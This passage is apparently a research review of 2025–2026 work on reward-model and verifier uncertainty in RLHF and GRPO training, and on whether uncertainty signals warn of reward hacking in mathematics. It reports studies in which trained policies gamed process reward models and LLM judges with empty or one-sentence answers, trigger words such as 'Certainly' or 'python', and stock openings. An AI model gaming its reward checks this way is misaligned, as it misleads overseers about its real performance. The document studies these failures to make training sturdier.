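Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the penalty from a worst-case argument. An imagined adversary may replace the believed distribution of the reward with a less favourable one, but pays a cost for moving away from it. The policy then receives the worst reward that the adversary can achieve after paying:

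adjusted reward = −β log E[exp(−r / β)]

The coefficient β sets the adversary's penalty. If β is very large, the formula returns the ordinary average. If β is close to zero, it returns the lowest reward considered possible. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it simplifies to μ − σ²/(2β), the mean minus the familiar variance penalty. Choosing among the average, the minimum and a variance penalty therefore means choosing how much to distrust the reward model and what distribution to assume for its errors.

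The assumed shape of the score distribution matters when a few models give much lower scores than the rest. Suppose eight reward models score a solution 0.9 and two score it 0.1, for an average of 0.74. With β at 1, the exact formula gives 0.68 and the normal approximation gives 0.69. With β at 0.05, the exact formula gives 0.18, while the approximation gives −0.28, which is lower than any of the ten scores.

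Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β by default to the coefficient that already controls how strongly training penalises drift from the reference model. In reasoning training, that default can make the penalty extreme. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used a coefficient of 0.005, which would multiply the variance by 100 and turn A's score of 0.9 into −8.1. Hahami and colleagues allow for a separate coefficient, but the developer then has to tune it. They also stress that this kind of penalty needs a calibrated variance, and they report no training experiments.

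### A penalty that delayed reward hacking

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, tested a penalty in training. Their reward model, PURM, learns from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. It outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and the policy receives

r′ = μ − λu

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The uncertainty u is not σ itself. It is the average overlap between the response's reward distribution and those of up to 10,000 earlier responses, with the overlap of two distributions given by

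overlap = √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

Identical distributions have an overlap of 1. If both standard deviations are 1, the overlap is 0.88 when the means are 1 apart and 0.04 when they are 5 apart. The idea is that a spread of 10 matters little if typical rewards differ by thousands.

A response whose score is far above all earlier ones overlaps with hardly any of them, so this definition gives it a low u and a small penalty. A newly discovered reward hack with an unusually high score would therefore look certain until enough similar responses had entered the comparison set.

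Sun and colleagues used PPO to train Qwen2.5-3B on prompts from a dataset about helpful and harmless answers. They used half of their preference data to train the reward model that supplied the reward, and the other half to train a separate reward model as a proxy for true quality. With a standard reward model supplying the reward, the separate model's score began to fall at around 1,500 steps. With PURM, the score peaked higher and began to fall at around 3,000 steps. An ensemble of five standard reward models delayed the decline only slightly.

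The results depended heavily on the penalty weight, λ. With λ at 0, PURM was slightly better than the standard reward model, so most of the delay seems to come from the penalty. With λ at 100, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. The successful setting was 10, at which ordinary chat responses, with an average uncertainty of 0.031, would lose about 0.3 points of reward, and responses from an unfamiliar mathematics dataset, at 0.058, would lose about 0.6.

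The penalty delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. Uncertainty fell sharply between steps 200 and 300, while reward was rising fast. Sun and colleagues interpret this as the policy finding an effective way to respond, and the separate reward model's scores support that interpretation at that stage. But uncertainty would also fall if the policy had found a response style that the reward model scored confidently but wrongly. The separate model was trained on the other half of the same data, so it might share the error. The experiment has no independent measure of quality, and it concerns preferences about chat responses, not the correctness of mathematics or code.

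### Uncertainty-aware GRPO

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, put the weight into GRPO's advantage. Their method, UARM, starts with a reward model that predicts quantiles of the reward. A conformal procedure on held-out cases then sets the width of each interval so that 90% of the intervals contain the true rating. The method converts an interval's width into a noise variance and computes each advantage as follows:

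1. Subtract the group's average noise variance from the variance of its scores. The remainder, s², is the estimated variance of true quality. If it would be negative, set it to a tiny positive number.
2. Divide each score's distance from the group mean by s.
3. Multiply the result by s² / (s² + σ²), where σ² is that rollout's own noise variance.

UARM keeps GRPO from enlarging tiny score differences that may be noise. If scores of 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89 each had a standard deviation of 0.05, the noise variance would far exceed the variance of the scores, so UARM would leave the group with almost no effect on the policy.

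UARM seems to overstate the noise when it converts interval width to a standard deviation. For 90% coverage, it divides the full width by 1.645, but a 90% interval of a normal distribution is 3.29 standard deviations wide. The result is twice the true standard deviation, which makes the noise variance four times too large and the method more cautious than its own assumptions require.

Pan and colleagues illustrate the purpose with four responses to a request for a brief tip. A concise and useful response scores 8, while a wordy one full of buzzwords scores 20. The group mean is 9, so GRPO gives the useful response an advantage of −0.15 and the wordy one +1.66. If the wordy response has a noise standard deviation of 10 and the others have 1, UARM would reduce the wordy response's advantage to about +0.40. But it would also slightly lower the useful response's advantage, to −0.22, because it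 still compares every score with the plain mean, which the unreliable 20 raises. Removing the wordy response would avoid this by taking the 20 out of the mean.

The experiments tested only the reward model. Pan and colleagues kept the half of the test cases with the lowest uncertainty and measured how much of the variation in human or AI ratings the predictions explained:

| Dataset | Random half, standard model | Strongest baseline | UARM |
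|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback (overall score) | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

The intervals were therefore good at identifying reliable predictions on fixed data. Pan and colleagues claim in the abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but they report no policy training and leave that evaluation to future work. They acknowledge that the intervals may become unreliable once the policy's responses drift away from the calibration data. All three datasets concern preference or safety ratings, like PURM's data.

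### Two judges and a rule for disagreement

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, did train policies, with judges that score each response against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. Their method, RaRE, combines two judges. Each judge gives a rating from 1 to 5 without writing a critique, and RaRE reads the probability of each of the five digits. From these it computes the judge's average rating E and the variance V of the rating. The reward is

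r = (1/5) × (c₁E₁ + c₂E₂) / (c₁ + c₂), with c = 1 / (1 + V)

If one judge puts all its probability on a rating of 4, its weight is 1. If the other splits its probability equally between ratings of 1 and 5, its average is 3, its variance is 4 and its weight is 0.2. The combined rating is 3.83, compared with 3.5 for a plain average. The weights only determine how much each judge contributes to the combined rating. If both judges split their probability equally between 1 and 5, the combined rating would be 3, and the rollout would count as much in the update as one for which both judges put all their probability on 3.

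RaRE's second rule, removal, applies when the judges' ratings of a rollout differ by more than 30% of the scale (1.2 points). It replaces the rollout's reward with the average reward of the group's other rollouts, so the rollout's advantage is zero.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 100 steps with eight rollouts per question. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics, gave these scores on 3,931 English prompts:

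| Judges in training | Rule | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | single judge | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | single judge | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini | single judge | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | plain average, removal | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | confidence weighting | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | plain average, removal | 0.295 |
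| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | confidence weighting, removal | **0.364** |

The full method beat the best single judge by 2.5 points. A plain average of Gemini and DeepSeek did worse than DeepSeek alone, and confidence weighting without removal did slightly worse than either of its two judges alone. Liu and colleagues call removal the most important part. It raised the score by 4.0 points for Gemini and DeepSeek with a plain average, and by 3.4 points for DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini with confidence weighting. But removal with a plain average was not enough for DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, which scored only 0.295. When GPT-4o mini supplied the whole reward and the second judge only identified disagreements, the score was 0.342, barely above the 0.339 for GPT-4o mini alone.

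GPT-4o mini also graded the HealthBench answers, which could favour policies trained on its ratings. Liu and colleagues therefore regraded the answers with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family. RaRE still scored highest, at 0.355 compared with 0.332 for the best single judge.

The result varied widely with the threshold. On a sample of 1,000 prompts, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 0.314 without removal and 0.330 with a threshold of 0.30. A threshold of 0.35 removed only 2% of rollouts, yet the score fell to 0.273. That seems too few rollouts to explain the drop, and differences between training runs are a more likely cause. The published confidence intervals for HealthBench don't account for those differences because they come from resampling the test prompts. The lead of 2.5 points is therefore less certain than its interval suggests.

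The science results were weaker. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with answer keys, RaRE averaged 0.412 over five training runs, compared with 0.406 for the best single judge. The difference is not statistically significant. Liu and colleagues trained only on medicine and science questions and did not test the method on competition mathematics or coding.

In additional runs pairing GPT-4o mini with a newer DeepSeek model, RaRE removed 25% of 25,600 rollouts because the two models disagreed, and GPT-4o mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of the removed rollouts. In one case, the rubric required the response to state that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The response argued the opposite, but GPT-4o mini rated it 4.99, while DeepSeek rated it 1.96.

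A rating of 4.99 out of 5 can have almost no variance, so GPT-4o mini had nearly full weight. Confidence weighting alone would have given this response a reward of at least 0.69. Removal prevented that, but it also discarded DeepSeek's lower rating, which was correct, so the policy learned nothing from the error. Using the lower rating would have discouraged the response, but it would have risked letting the stricter judge's mistakes determine the reward. If both judges had made the same mistake, which the correlated errors in Kohli's panel suggest would happen often, there would have been no disagreement to act on.

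### Whether the ensemble kept responses short

Training with a single judge made responses much longer. On the sample of 1,000 prompts, the average length rose from 1,610 characters before training to 3,869 with GPT-4o mini as the judge and 4,260 with DeepSeek. With gpt-oss-120b, 97% of responses reached a 4,000-character limit. Longer medical answers may satisfy more criteria, but judges also tend to give longer answers higher scores regardless of quality.

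Liu and colleagues did not establish that the ensemble curbed this growth in response length. Their table of average lengths covers only single judges, although a plot of length during training includes the ensembles. Among the ensembles, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair with removal produced the shortest responses, but responses also stayed relatively short when Gemini was the only judge. That ensemble's responses were substantially shorter when training updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, so the ensemble alone had not removed the problem.

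With GPT-4o mini as the only judge, an explicit length penalty did cut the average length to 1,815 characters, and it raised the score from 0.296 to 0.314. For a known exploit such as length, a direct penalty seems more dependable than relying on two judges to disagree.

### Escalation to a proof checker

JURY-RL, the method of Chen and colleagues, needs no answer key. The policy writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem, and the most common final answer becomes the candidate. One model translates the problem and the candidate answer into Lean, a language for formal proofs, another checks the translation, and a third tries to prove the statement. If Lean accepts a proof, the solutions with that answer receive a reward of 1 and the others receive 0.

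If no proof goes through, the answer may be wrong, or the translation or the proof search may have failed. JURY-RL then uses a fallback reward called ResZero. Let α be the share of rollouts that gave the candidate answer. For each remaining rollout, let z be the share of the other minority rollouts that agree with it, and let z̄ be the average of z. The rewards are

minority answer: α(z − z̄) + cα²

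candidate answer: −cα + cα²

These add up to zero over the group. The constant c sets the penalty on the candidate, and Chen and colleagues used 0.01.

Suppose four rollouts on Tim's cable problem answer 34, three answer 42 and one answers 26. If the proof attempt for 34 fails, the rewards are −0.0025 for 34, +0.086 for 42 and −0.248 for 26. GRPO's normalisation turns these into advantages of −0.02, +0.84 and −2.42. These advantages hardly penalise the candidate, 34, and mainly reinforce 42, the second most common answer, which is wrong here and unverified.

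The penalty on the candidate also depends strongly on how the minority splits. If the other four rollouts had given four different answers, each would have received +0.0025. Normalisation would then have given each of the four wrong answers an advantage of +1 and the correct one an advantage of −1, whatever the value of c.

Despite these problems, the fallback worked better than the alternatives that Chen and colleagues tested. They trained three models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on 7,500 MATH problems and evaluated them on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, code and general tasks. Averaged over the three models, the results were:

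| Reward when the proof check is inconclusive | Average score |
|---|---|
| ResZero | **37.1** |
| Zero for every rollout | 35.8 |
| Reward for a randomly selected answer | 31.7 |
| Reward for the most common answer | 31.0 |

Training with an answer key averaged 37.0. Giving every rollout in an unproved group zero reward effectively removes the group from the update, which lost only 1.3 points. Rewarding the most common answer in those groups anyway was much worse. Qwen2.5-7B then scored 0% on AIME 2024, compared with 11.7% when unproved groups received zero.

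The stronger check also makes mistakes. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers that the Lean pipeline accepted were correct, compared with 75.9% for a language-model judge. Lean's core accepts only valid proofs, so these false acceptances come from earlier stages, such as a translation that doesn't match the problem. The pipeline also failed to certify 12% of correct answers. The translation model produced usable statements for 97% of the problems in one olympiad-style benchmark but only 67% of those in AIME 2025, so the fallback would apply more often to hard problems.

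The check initially added about 200 seconds to a 100-second training step. The language-model judge added 80 seconds. Storing past results reduces the added time as training continues, because the policy tends to repeat answers.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) describes a way to limit the number of checks. One small classifier predicts whether the policy's consensus answer to a question is reliable, and another estimates how much the policy would gain from a label. Training keeps the consensus answers predicted to be reliable, sends the other questions for annotation if a label would be valuable, and drops the rest. Rejected answers may also be worth rechecking. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a lightweight appeals process to estimate how often a checker rejects correct answers, and corrects the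 rewards accordingly.

### Correct answers to hard problems

Verifiers are often least certain about unusual solutions and hard problems, where the policy has the most to learn. Suppose the only correct solution in a group scores 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and three wrong ones score 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The correct solution has an advantage of +1.73. Subtracting one standard deviation from each score lowers the correct solution to 0.30 and the wrong ones to 0.33, so the correct solution's advantage becomes −1.73 and training would teach the policy to avoid it.

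Some methods penalise uncommon correct answers. *Beyond Correctness* (He, Ren and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to prefer correct answers that a model gave in at least half of its samples to correct answers that it gave less often, because rare correct answers may be lucky guesses. This frequency measures the answering model's confidence, not the verifier's, but the risk is the same, since a rare correct answer to a hard problem may also be a genuine discovery. When the reward model chose the best of five answers, accuracy averaged 47.55%, barely above the 47.43% for a version trained on correctness alone.

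For a group of models that reward themselves by consensus, *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) reduces the influence of the majority answer when the consensus looks unreliable. It also avoids suppressing minority answers too strongly, because one of them may be correct.

Removing rollouts shrinks the training signal, though it does not reverse an advantage in this way. If the only correct rollout is removed and the remaining scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. The same happens if only one rollout is left, because its score is the group average. In RaRE's tests on medical questions, a strict threshold that removed 14% of rollouts gave a score of 0.251, lower than the untrained model's 0.266. Liu and colleagues also tried storing the removed rollouts and using them later in training, but this brought no improvement.

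### Discounts that cancel within a group

GRPO compares rollouts only with others in the same group, so it can erase a discount applied equally to all of them. If rollouts A, B, C and D all had a standard deviation of 0.3, subtracting 0.3 from every score would leave the advantages unchanged. Halving every score would also leave them unchanged, because the group's spread would halve too. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) relies on the same property. It grades a whole group on one random subset of the rubric's criteria, and any scaling factor that depends only on that subset cancels out.

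If the policy moves into an area where the verifier is unsure about everything, average uncertainty would rise, but a penalty inside the reward would not slow the updates because normalisation would cancel it. Applying the weight after normalisation, as UARM does, avoids this problem. With a standard deviation of 0.3 on all four rollouts, UARM's estimated noise would exceed the variance of the scores, and the whole group would have almost no influence. With a standard deviation of 0.2, every advantage would shrink by about 38%.

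Omitting the division by the group's spread solves only part of the problem. Multiplying every reward in the group by the same factor would then have an effect, but subtracting the group mean would still cancel any constant subtracted from every reward.

### Learning to look certain

A penalty of kσ rewards the policy for low uncertainty as well as for high scores. Two solutions may both score 0.8 and be equally likely to be correct, but if their standard deviations are 0.20 and 0.05, their rewards with k = 1 are 0.60 and 0.75. Training then favours whatever lowered the verifier's uncertainty. This could be a clearer derivation, but it could also be a familiar format, a confident tone or a shorter solution that leaves out the difficult step.

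*UCPO* (2026) analyses a related failure, in which the policy receives a fixed reward for saying that it is uncertain. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and a statement of uncertainty 0.5. If 5% of rollouts are correct and 10% state uncertainty, the two groups exert roughly equal total pressure on the policy. If 20% state uncertainty and 5% are still correct, the uncertain rollouts exert about 1.6 times as much total pressure as the correct ones. The policy can then learn to state uncertainty instead of solving problems. This example concerns the policy's uncertainty rather than the verifier's, but it shows how a policy can learn to pursue a confidence term for its own sake.

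Removal and escalation create a similar incentive near their thresholds. If a wrong solution gets a high verifier score but its uncertainty is above the threshold, it gets no reinforcement under removal and may be caught under escalation. A slightly different version with uncertainty below the threshold gets the full reward. Over many updates, the policy may therefore produce fewer false acceptances with high uncertainty and more with low uncertainty, like rollout H.

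## Whether uncertainty warns of reward hacking in mathematics training

In mathematics, researchers can use an answer key as the trusted check to see when a policy's reward diverges from its true accuracy. The two diverged in several training runs from 2025 and 2026, under both process reward models and generative verifiers. It is less clear whether the verifier's uncertainty would have given any warning. The evidence is mostly indirect and comes from the policies' outputs and the kinds of verifier error they exploited.

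### Policies trained on a PRM's score

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the 2024 AIME competition, with a PRM's score as the only reward. They did two runs, each with a different PRM.

In one run, the reward was the last step's score from Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, a model that predicts success. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. The policy had learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions.

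In the other run, the reward was the lowest step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which checks for wrong steps. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to 0%. By then the policy's whole answer was one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step.

To find out how much of the Skywork gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to the 2025 AIME problems while keeping the mathematics the same. The average score was 0.246 for the untrained policy, 0.641 for the trained one and 0.472 for the reworded solutions. The share of the gain that disappeared was

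(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 = 43%

In a separate test, rewording ordinary solutions lowered the average score by only 0.02 for the larger 7B Skywork model and 0.01 for the Qwen PRM. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the other 57% of the gain to content, but the reasoning may not have improved, since a longer chain of false steps also changes the content.

These runs are an extreme test, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model can solve almost no AIME problems and so earns little reward for correct solutions. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained on easier problems from MATH, using the product of the Qwen PRM's step scores as the reward. The resulting 1.5B policy solved 31.16% of grade-school problems in GSM8K, compared with 71.11% for a separate run rewarded by an answer checker. A 7B policy did not collapse, scoring 92.00% with the PRM reward and 92.33% with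 the answer checker. Size may not be the only reason for the difference, because the 7B runs updated only a small set of added weights.

The outcome also depended on the training problems. When Agrawal and colleagues trained only on the MATH problems that the 1.5B model still failed on every attempt after a first round of training, accuracy on GSM8K was 64.52% with the PRM reward and 49.43% with the answer checker. A PRM can therefore help when the checker gives every rollout zero. Their method, VeriGate, uses the PRM only for such groups of rollouts, and a model trained with it on the full set reached 72.10%.

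### Why summed step rewards collapse sooner

Developers doubted that PRMs worked well as training rewards long before these experiments. The paper on DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model from January 2025, listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's developers suggested that checkable answers already give enough signal in mathematics and code, and that PRMs introduce their own failures, including step-level reward hacking.

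Cheng and colleagues traced much of the problem to adding up step rewards. Their PRM gave high scores to steps that planned a solution and negative scores to steps that contained errors. The usual rule credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores. PURE, their proposed method, gives the solution's lowest score to every step up to and including the worst one, and zero to later steps. The invented solution below has two planning steps followed by two wrong ones.

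| Step | PRM score | Credit with the sum | Credit with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First planning step | +0.8 | +0.8 | −0.5 |
| Second planning step | +0.8 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| First wrong step | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Second wrong step | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

The sum encourages the first planning step and discourages the attempt to solve the problem, so the policy learns to plan and then stop. The minimum discourages everything that led to the worst step, much as a wrong final answer would.

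In experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training collapsed at step 25 when it used the sum. By step 80, the average score on five benchmarks was about 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. When it used the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the best saved version averaged 49.3, compared with 48.3 for training on an answer key.

But the minimum doesn't remove the incentive to stop early. If the solution in the table ended after its planning steps, its lowest score would rise from −0.5 to +0.8. At step 270 of the PURE run, accuracy dropped sharply while the PRM reward increased. Cheng and colleagues link this to a hack in which the policy writes "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. The PRM reads from left to right, so its score for such a step can't reflect that no solution follows. Tiwari and colleagues' second run also used the minimum and ended with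 a similarly empty answer.

Rewarding correct final answers on a tenth of the problems kept PURE stable and raised its average to 53.3. In the experiments in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, rewarding the same proportion neither reliably improved the final result nor delayed the hacking. One policy learned to stop after writing a single correct step, which earned a high score.

### Generative verifiers

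Policies have also exploited language models that judge whole answers. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), the reward from a fine-tuned generative verifier diverged from true accuracy near training step 450. A discriminative verifier in the same study resisted hacking. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) notes that the language-model verifiers in the 2025 study were more accurate than rules on a fixed set of answers, yet training with them produced worse policies.

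The exploits can be very simple. Gupta and Joshi report that responses containing only a single symbol or a stock opening have an average false acceptance rate of 80.6% with Llama-3-70B as the judge, 66.8% with Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% with GPT-4o. In one training run, 94% of the policy's outputs became just the words "Thought Process:". In a separate experiment on MATH, where the judge gave only yes-or-no verdicts, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, most of them to empty outputs within about 170 steps.

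Training against a judge doesn't always fail this way. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained for 100 steps on a calibrated judge's confidence that finished 4.0 points ahead of one trained on random rewards. Its behaviour changed in the same way as a policy trained on an answer key, which suggests real learning. However, a comparison with an ordinary judge's token probabilities was inconclusive (+1.3 points, 95% interval −0.5 to +3.1), so calibration may not explain the gain. The run was also shorter than the 270 and 450 steps at which other runs began to fail.

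### Confident scores on worthless solutions

If we treat a PRM's score as a probability, a score of 1.0 has zero entropy. Uncertainty calculated this way would have vanished in Tiwari and colleagues' second run just as accuracy reached 0%. The Skywork run is less clear-cut. Entropy is 0.47 bits at a score of 0.1, 1 bit at 0.5 and 0.72 bits at 0.8, so uncertainty might have risen for a while before falling. But real improvement from 0.1 to 0.8 would produce the same curve, because entropy calculated from the score alone contains no information beyond the score.

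Sampling several critiques per step, as in CoT Entropy, would provide extra information, but probably not about the one-sentence answer. That sentence contains no mathematical error, so even a perfect judge of steps would approve it every time. The same is true of a response that stops after one correct step. In both cases the verdict is right, but the reward fails because a response can be free of errors without solving the problem. This is an inference from how the policies behaved, since nobody sampled critiques of these outputs.

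A PRM that forecasts success should do better here. For a policy that solves 3% of problems, a calibrated forecast would average about 0.03, so an average reward of 0.8 would be about 0.77 too high. But a developer needs an answer key to find this error, and comparing the rewards with the key will expose the hacking without any uncertainty estimate.

Training can also break down when the step rewards are sound. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which step rewards were calculated from fresh continuations of the current policy's own solutions, instead of by a trained PRM, and added to a reward for correct final answers. With a low weight on the step rewards, accuracy ended within 3 points of training on final answers alone. With a high weight, it fell from 25% to 12%. Yet the part of the update that came from comparing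 steps kept pointing in almost the same direction as an independent estimate of what would improve accuracy, with a similarity of 0.97 to 1.00. The randomness of the policy's outputs nearly tripled, and the policy drifted about 30 times further from its starting point than in runs with a low weight. Monitoring the policy would therefore have revealed the problem, but measuring the verifier's reliability would not, because the step rewards were sound.

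### Random errors and exploitable errors

How well uncertainty works as a warning also depends on which verifier errors harm training. Random errors only scale down the learning signal, by the factor J (1 minus the sum of the two error rates), but a policy can learn to trigger consistent errors.

Egashira and colleagues compared the two kinds using sums of decimal numbers, where they could compute every correct answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with deliberately faulty checkers and then tested them on new sums. Before this training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of the new sums, respectively, under the same sampling settings as in training.

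| Fault in the checker | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

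J is 0.5 for both of the random faults, yet training still achieved most of the improvement. The consistent false acceptances did far more harm, even when they were rare at the start. J does not predict this harm because it reflects only the policy's outputs at one moment. Once every output contains the trigger, the checker accepts everything and J is zero.

The two trigger words had such different effects because of the habits that came with them. A policy rewarded for "Certainly" put the word in front of mostly sound arithmetic. One rewarded for "python" wrote code-like text followed by an arbitrary number. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

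C(t) = average true advantage of the outputs that contain t

The true advantage is the one that an error-free checker would give. A negative C(t) means that outputs with the trigger are usually worse than the rest of their group. Four phrases used as triggers for OLMo show how it interacts with frequency:

| Trigger phrase | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
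|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last two phrases had almost the same conditional advantage. The rarer one disappeared before it could do damage, but the more common one became dominant, and the policy eventually repeated its instructions instead of answering.

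Egashira and colleagues also made the triggers work only some of the time. If a language-model judge had such a weakness, repeated verdicts on the same output would disagree, and the amount of disagreement would follow from how often the trigger worked. The entropies below are calculated on that assumption, and the results are those for "python":

| How often "python" worked | Entropy of repeated verdicts | Effect on training |
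|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | slight delay; the policy did not exploit it |
| 80% | 0.72 bits | long delay without full collapse |
| 100% | 0 bits | collapse |

On this reading, disagreement among critiques would be greatest for the version that did the least harm and absent for the one that destroyed the policy. The result holds only for "python". Unreliable versions of "Certainly" and the approximate-answer fault also did less harm than the reliable ones, but Egashira and colleagues do not report that the policy ignored them.

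Comparing expected rewards suggests why the 50% trigger failed and why it might succeed elsewhere. If outputs with the trigger are always wrong and the trigger works with probability p, their average reward is p. The average reward for an honest attempt is a, its probability of being correct. Using the trigger therefore gives a higher average reward only while p is greater than a. On the decimal sums, honest accuracy could rise above 80%, so a trigger that worked half the time soon gave less reward than honest attempts. The Qwen run with the 80% trigger is also consistent with this explanation, since it began to collapse and then recovered after about step 100.

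On problems that the policy can hardly ever solve, even an unreliable trigger increases its reward. With an honest accuracy of 3%, as in Tiwari and colleagues' first run, a trigger that fooled a judge in one critique out of ten would bring more than three times the reward of honest attempts. The judge's verdicts would then have an entropy of 0.47 bits, so sampling several critiques could reveal the trigger. The policy would gain by finding more reliable triggers, and the entropy would fall again. If this reasoning is right, uncertainty is most useful early in training on hard problems, and a later fall in uncertainty does not prove that the danger has passed. No experiment has tested this prediction directly.

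### Disagreement between separately trained verifiers

Critiques from one judge miss the same errors, but a second verifier may catch them. Hacked solutions are often unlike anything in a verifier's training data. Nothing in training forces two PRMs to give similar scores to "Happy Birthday." as a response to a geometry problem, so there is some reason to expect them to disagree.

The two PRMs that Tiwari and colleagues studied had different weaknesses. When they inserted a false assumption into a solution, the Qwen PRM's score fell by 0.78 on average, while the 7B Skywork model's fell by only 0.15. The Qwen PRM might therefore have given low scores to the elaborate but flawed solutions that the Skywork PRM scored highly. The Skywork PRM, which predicts success, might have given a low score to the empty sentence that the Qwen PRM scored highly. Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining complementary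 PRMs, but they did not use either PRM to score the solutions that hacked the other, or train against both at once.

Agrawal and colleagues did score a hacked policy's solutions with a second PRM. The policy had trained on the Qwen PRM, and the second was Math-Shepherd, whose training labels came from sampled continuations:

| Policy | Score from the Qwen PRM | Score from Math-Shepherd | Reward from the answer checker |
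|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the PRM's score | 0.508 | 0.033 | 0.017 |
| Trained with VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 0.016 |

The gap between the two PRMs is 0.475 for the hacked policy and 0.059 for VeriGate, which clearly separates the policies. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that disagreement can expose hacking in mathematics. But both policies gave wrong answers more than 98% of the time in this test. VeriGate's small gap therefore shows only that it had not learned to get high scores from one PRM in particular, not that its solutions were correct.

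Solution length may also explain part of the large gap. Agrawal and colleagues found that hacked solutions have more steps, and they compute the reward by multiplying the step scores. If Math-Shepherd gave every step 0.9, a solution with 10 steps would score 0.35 and one with 30 steps would score 0.04. Comparing average step scores would show whether the two PRMs scored the steps differently.

How often judges disagree about the simple exploits depends heavily on which judges are used. Gupta and Joshi report false acceptance rates of 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. If these rates cover the same inputs, Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o must disagree on at least 66% of them (80.6 − 14.6), while Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B must both accept at least 47% (80.6 + 66.8 − 100). A policy that found the exploits accepted by both Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B would get full reward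 from both without causing any disagreement.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) gives the general reason. The error of each verifier m on a solution consists of two parts:

error of verifier m = s + dₘ

Here s is the average error of the group and dₘ is verifier m's error minus s, so the dₘ add up to zero. Averaging the scores removes the dₘ and leaves s. Disagreement depends only on the dₘ, so it is the same for any value of s. A policy trained on the average score gets more reward by increasing s, which disagreement can't measure. Removing rollouts on which judges disagree, as RaRE does, adds to this incentive.

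Tiwari and colleagues' rephrasing test suggests another signal, the variation in scores across several rewordings of a solution. Rewording lowered the hacked Skywork scores by 0.169, about eight times the drop for ordinary solutions, although that smaller drop was measured on the larger Skywork model. This variation could reveal a policy that exploits particular phrases, but it would probably miss the one-sentence answer, because a reworded version would be just as empty and free of errors.

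### What the training runs recorded

A search of papers from 2026 found no study that logged a verifier's uncertainty while reward hacking set in on mathematics. Among the nearest studies, Tiwari and colleagues tracked reward and accuracy; Cheng and colleagues tracked about 20 quantities, including response length and repetition; and Egashira and colleagues tracked the checker's error rates. Agrawal and colleagues plotted the PRM and answer-checker rewards over training, but their comparison with a second PRM is a single set of averages, so it does not show whether the gap opened before or after accuracy fell.

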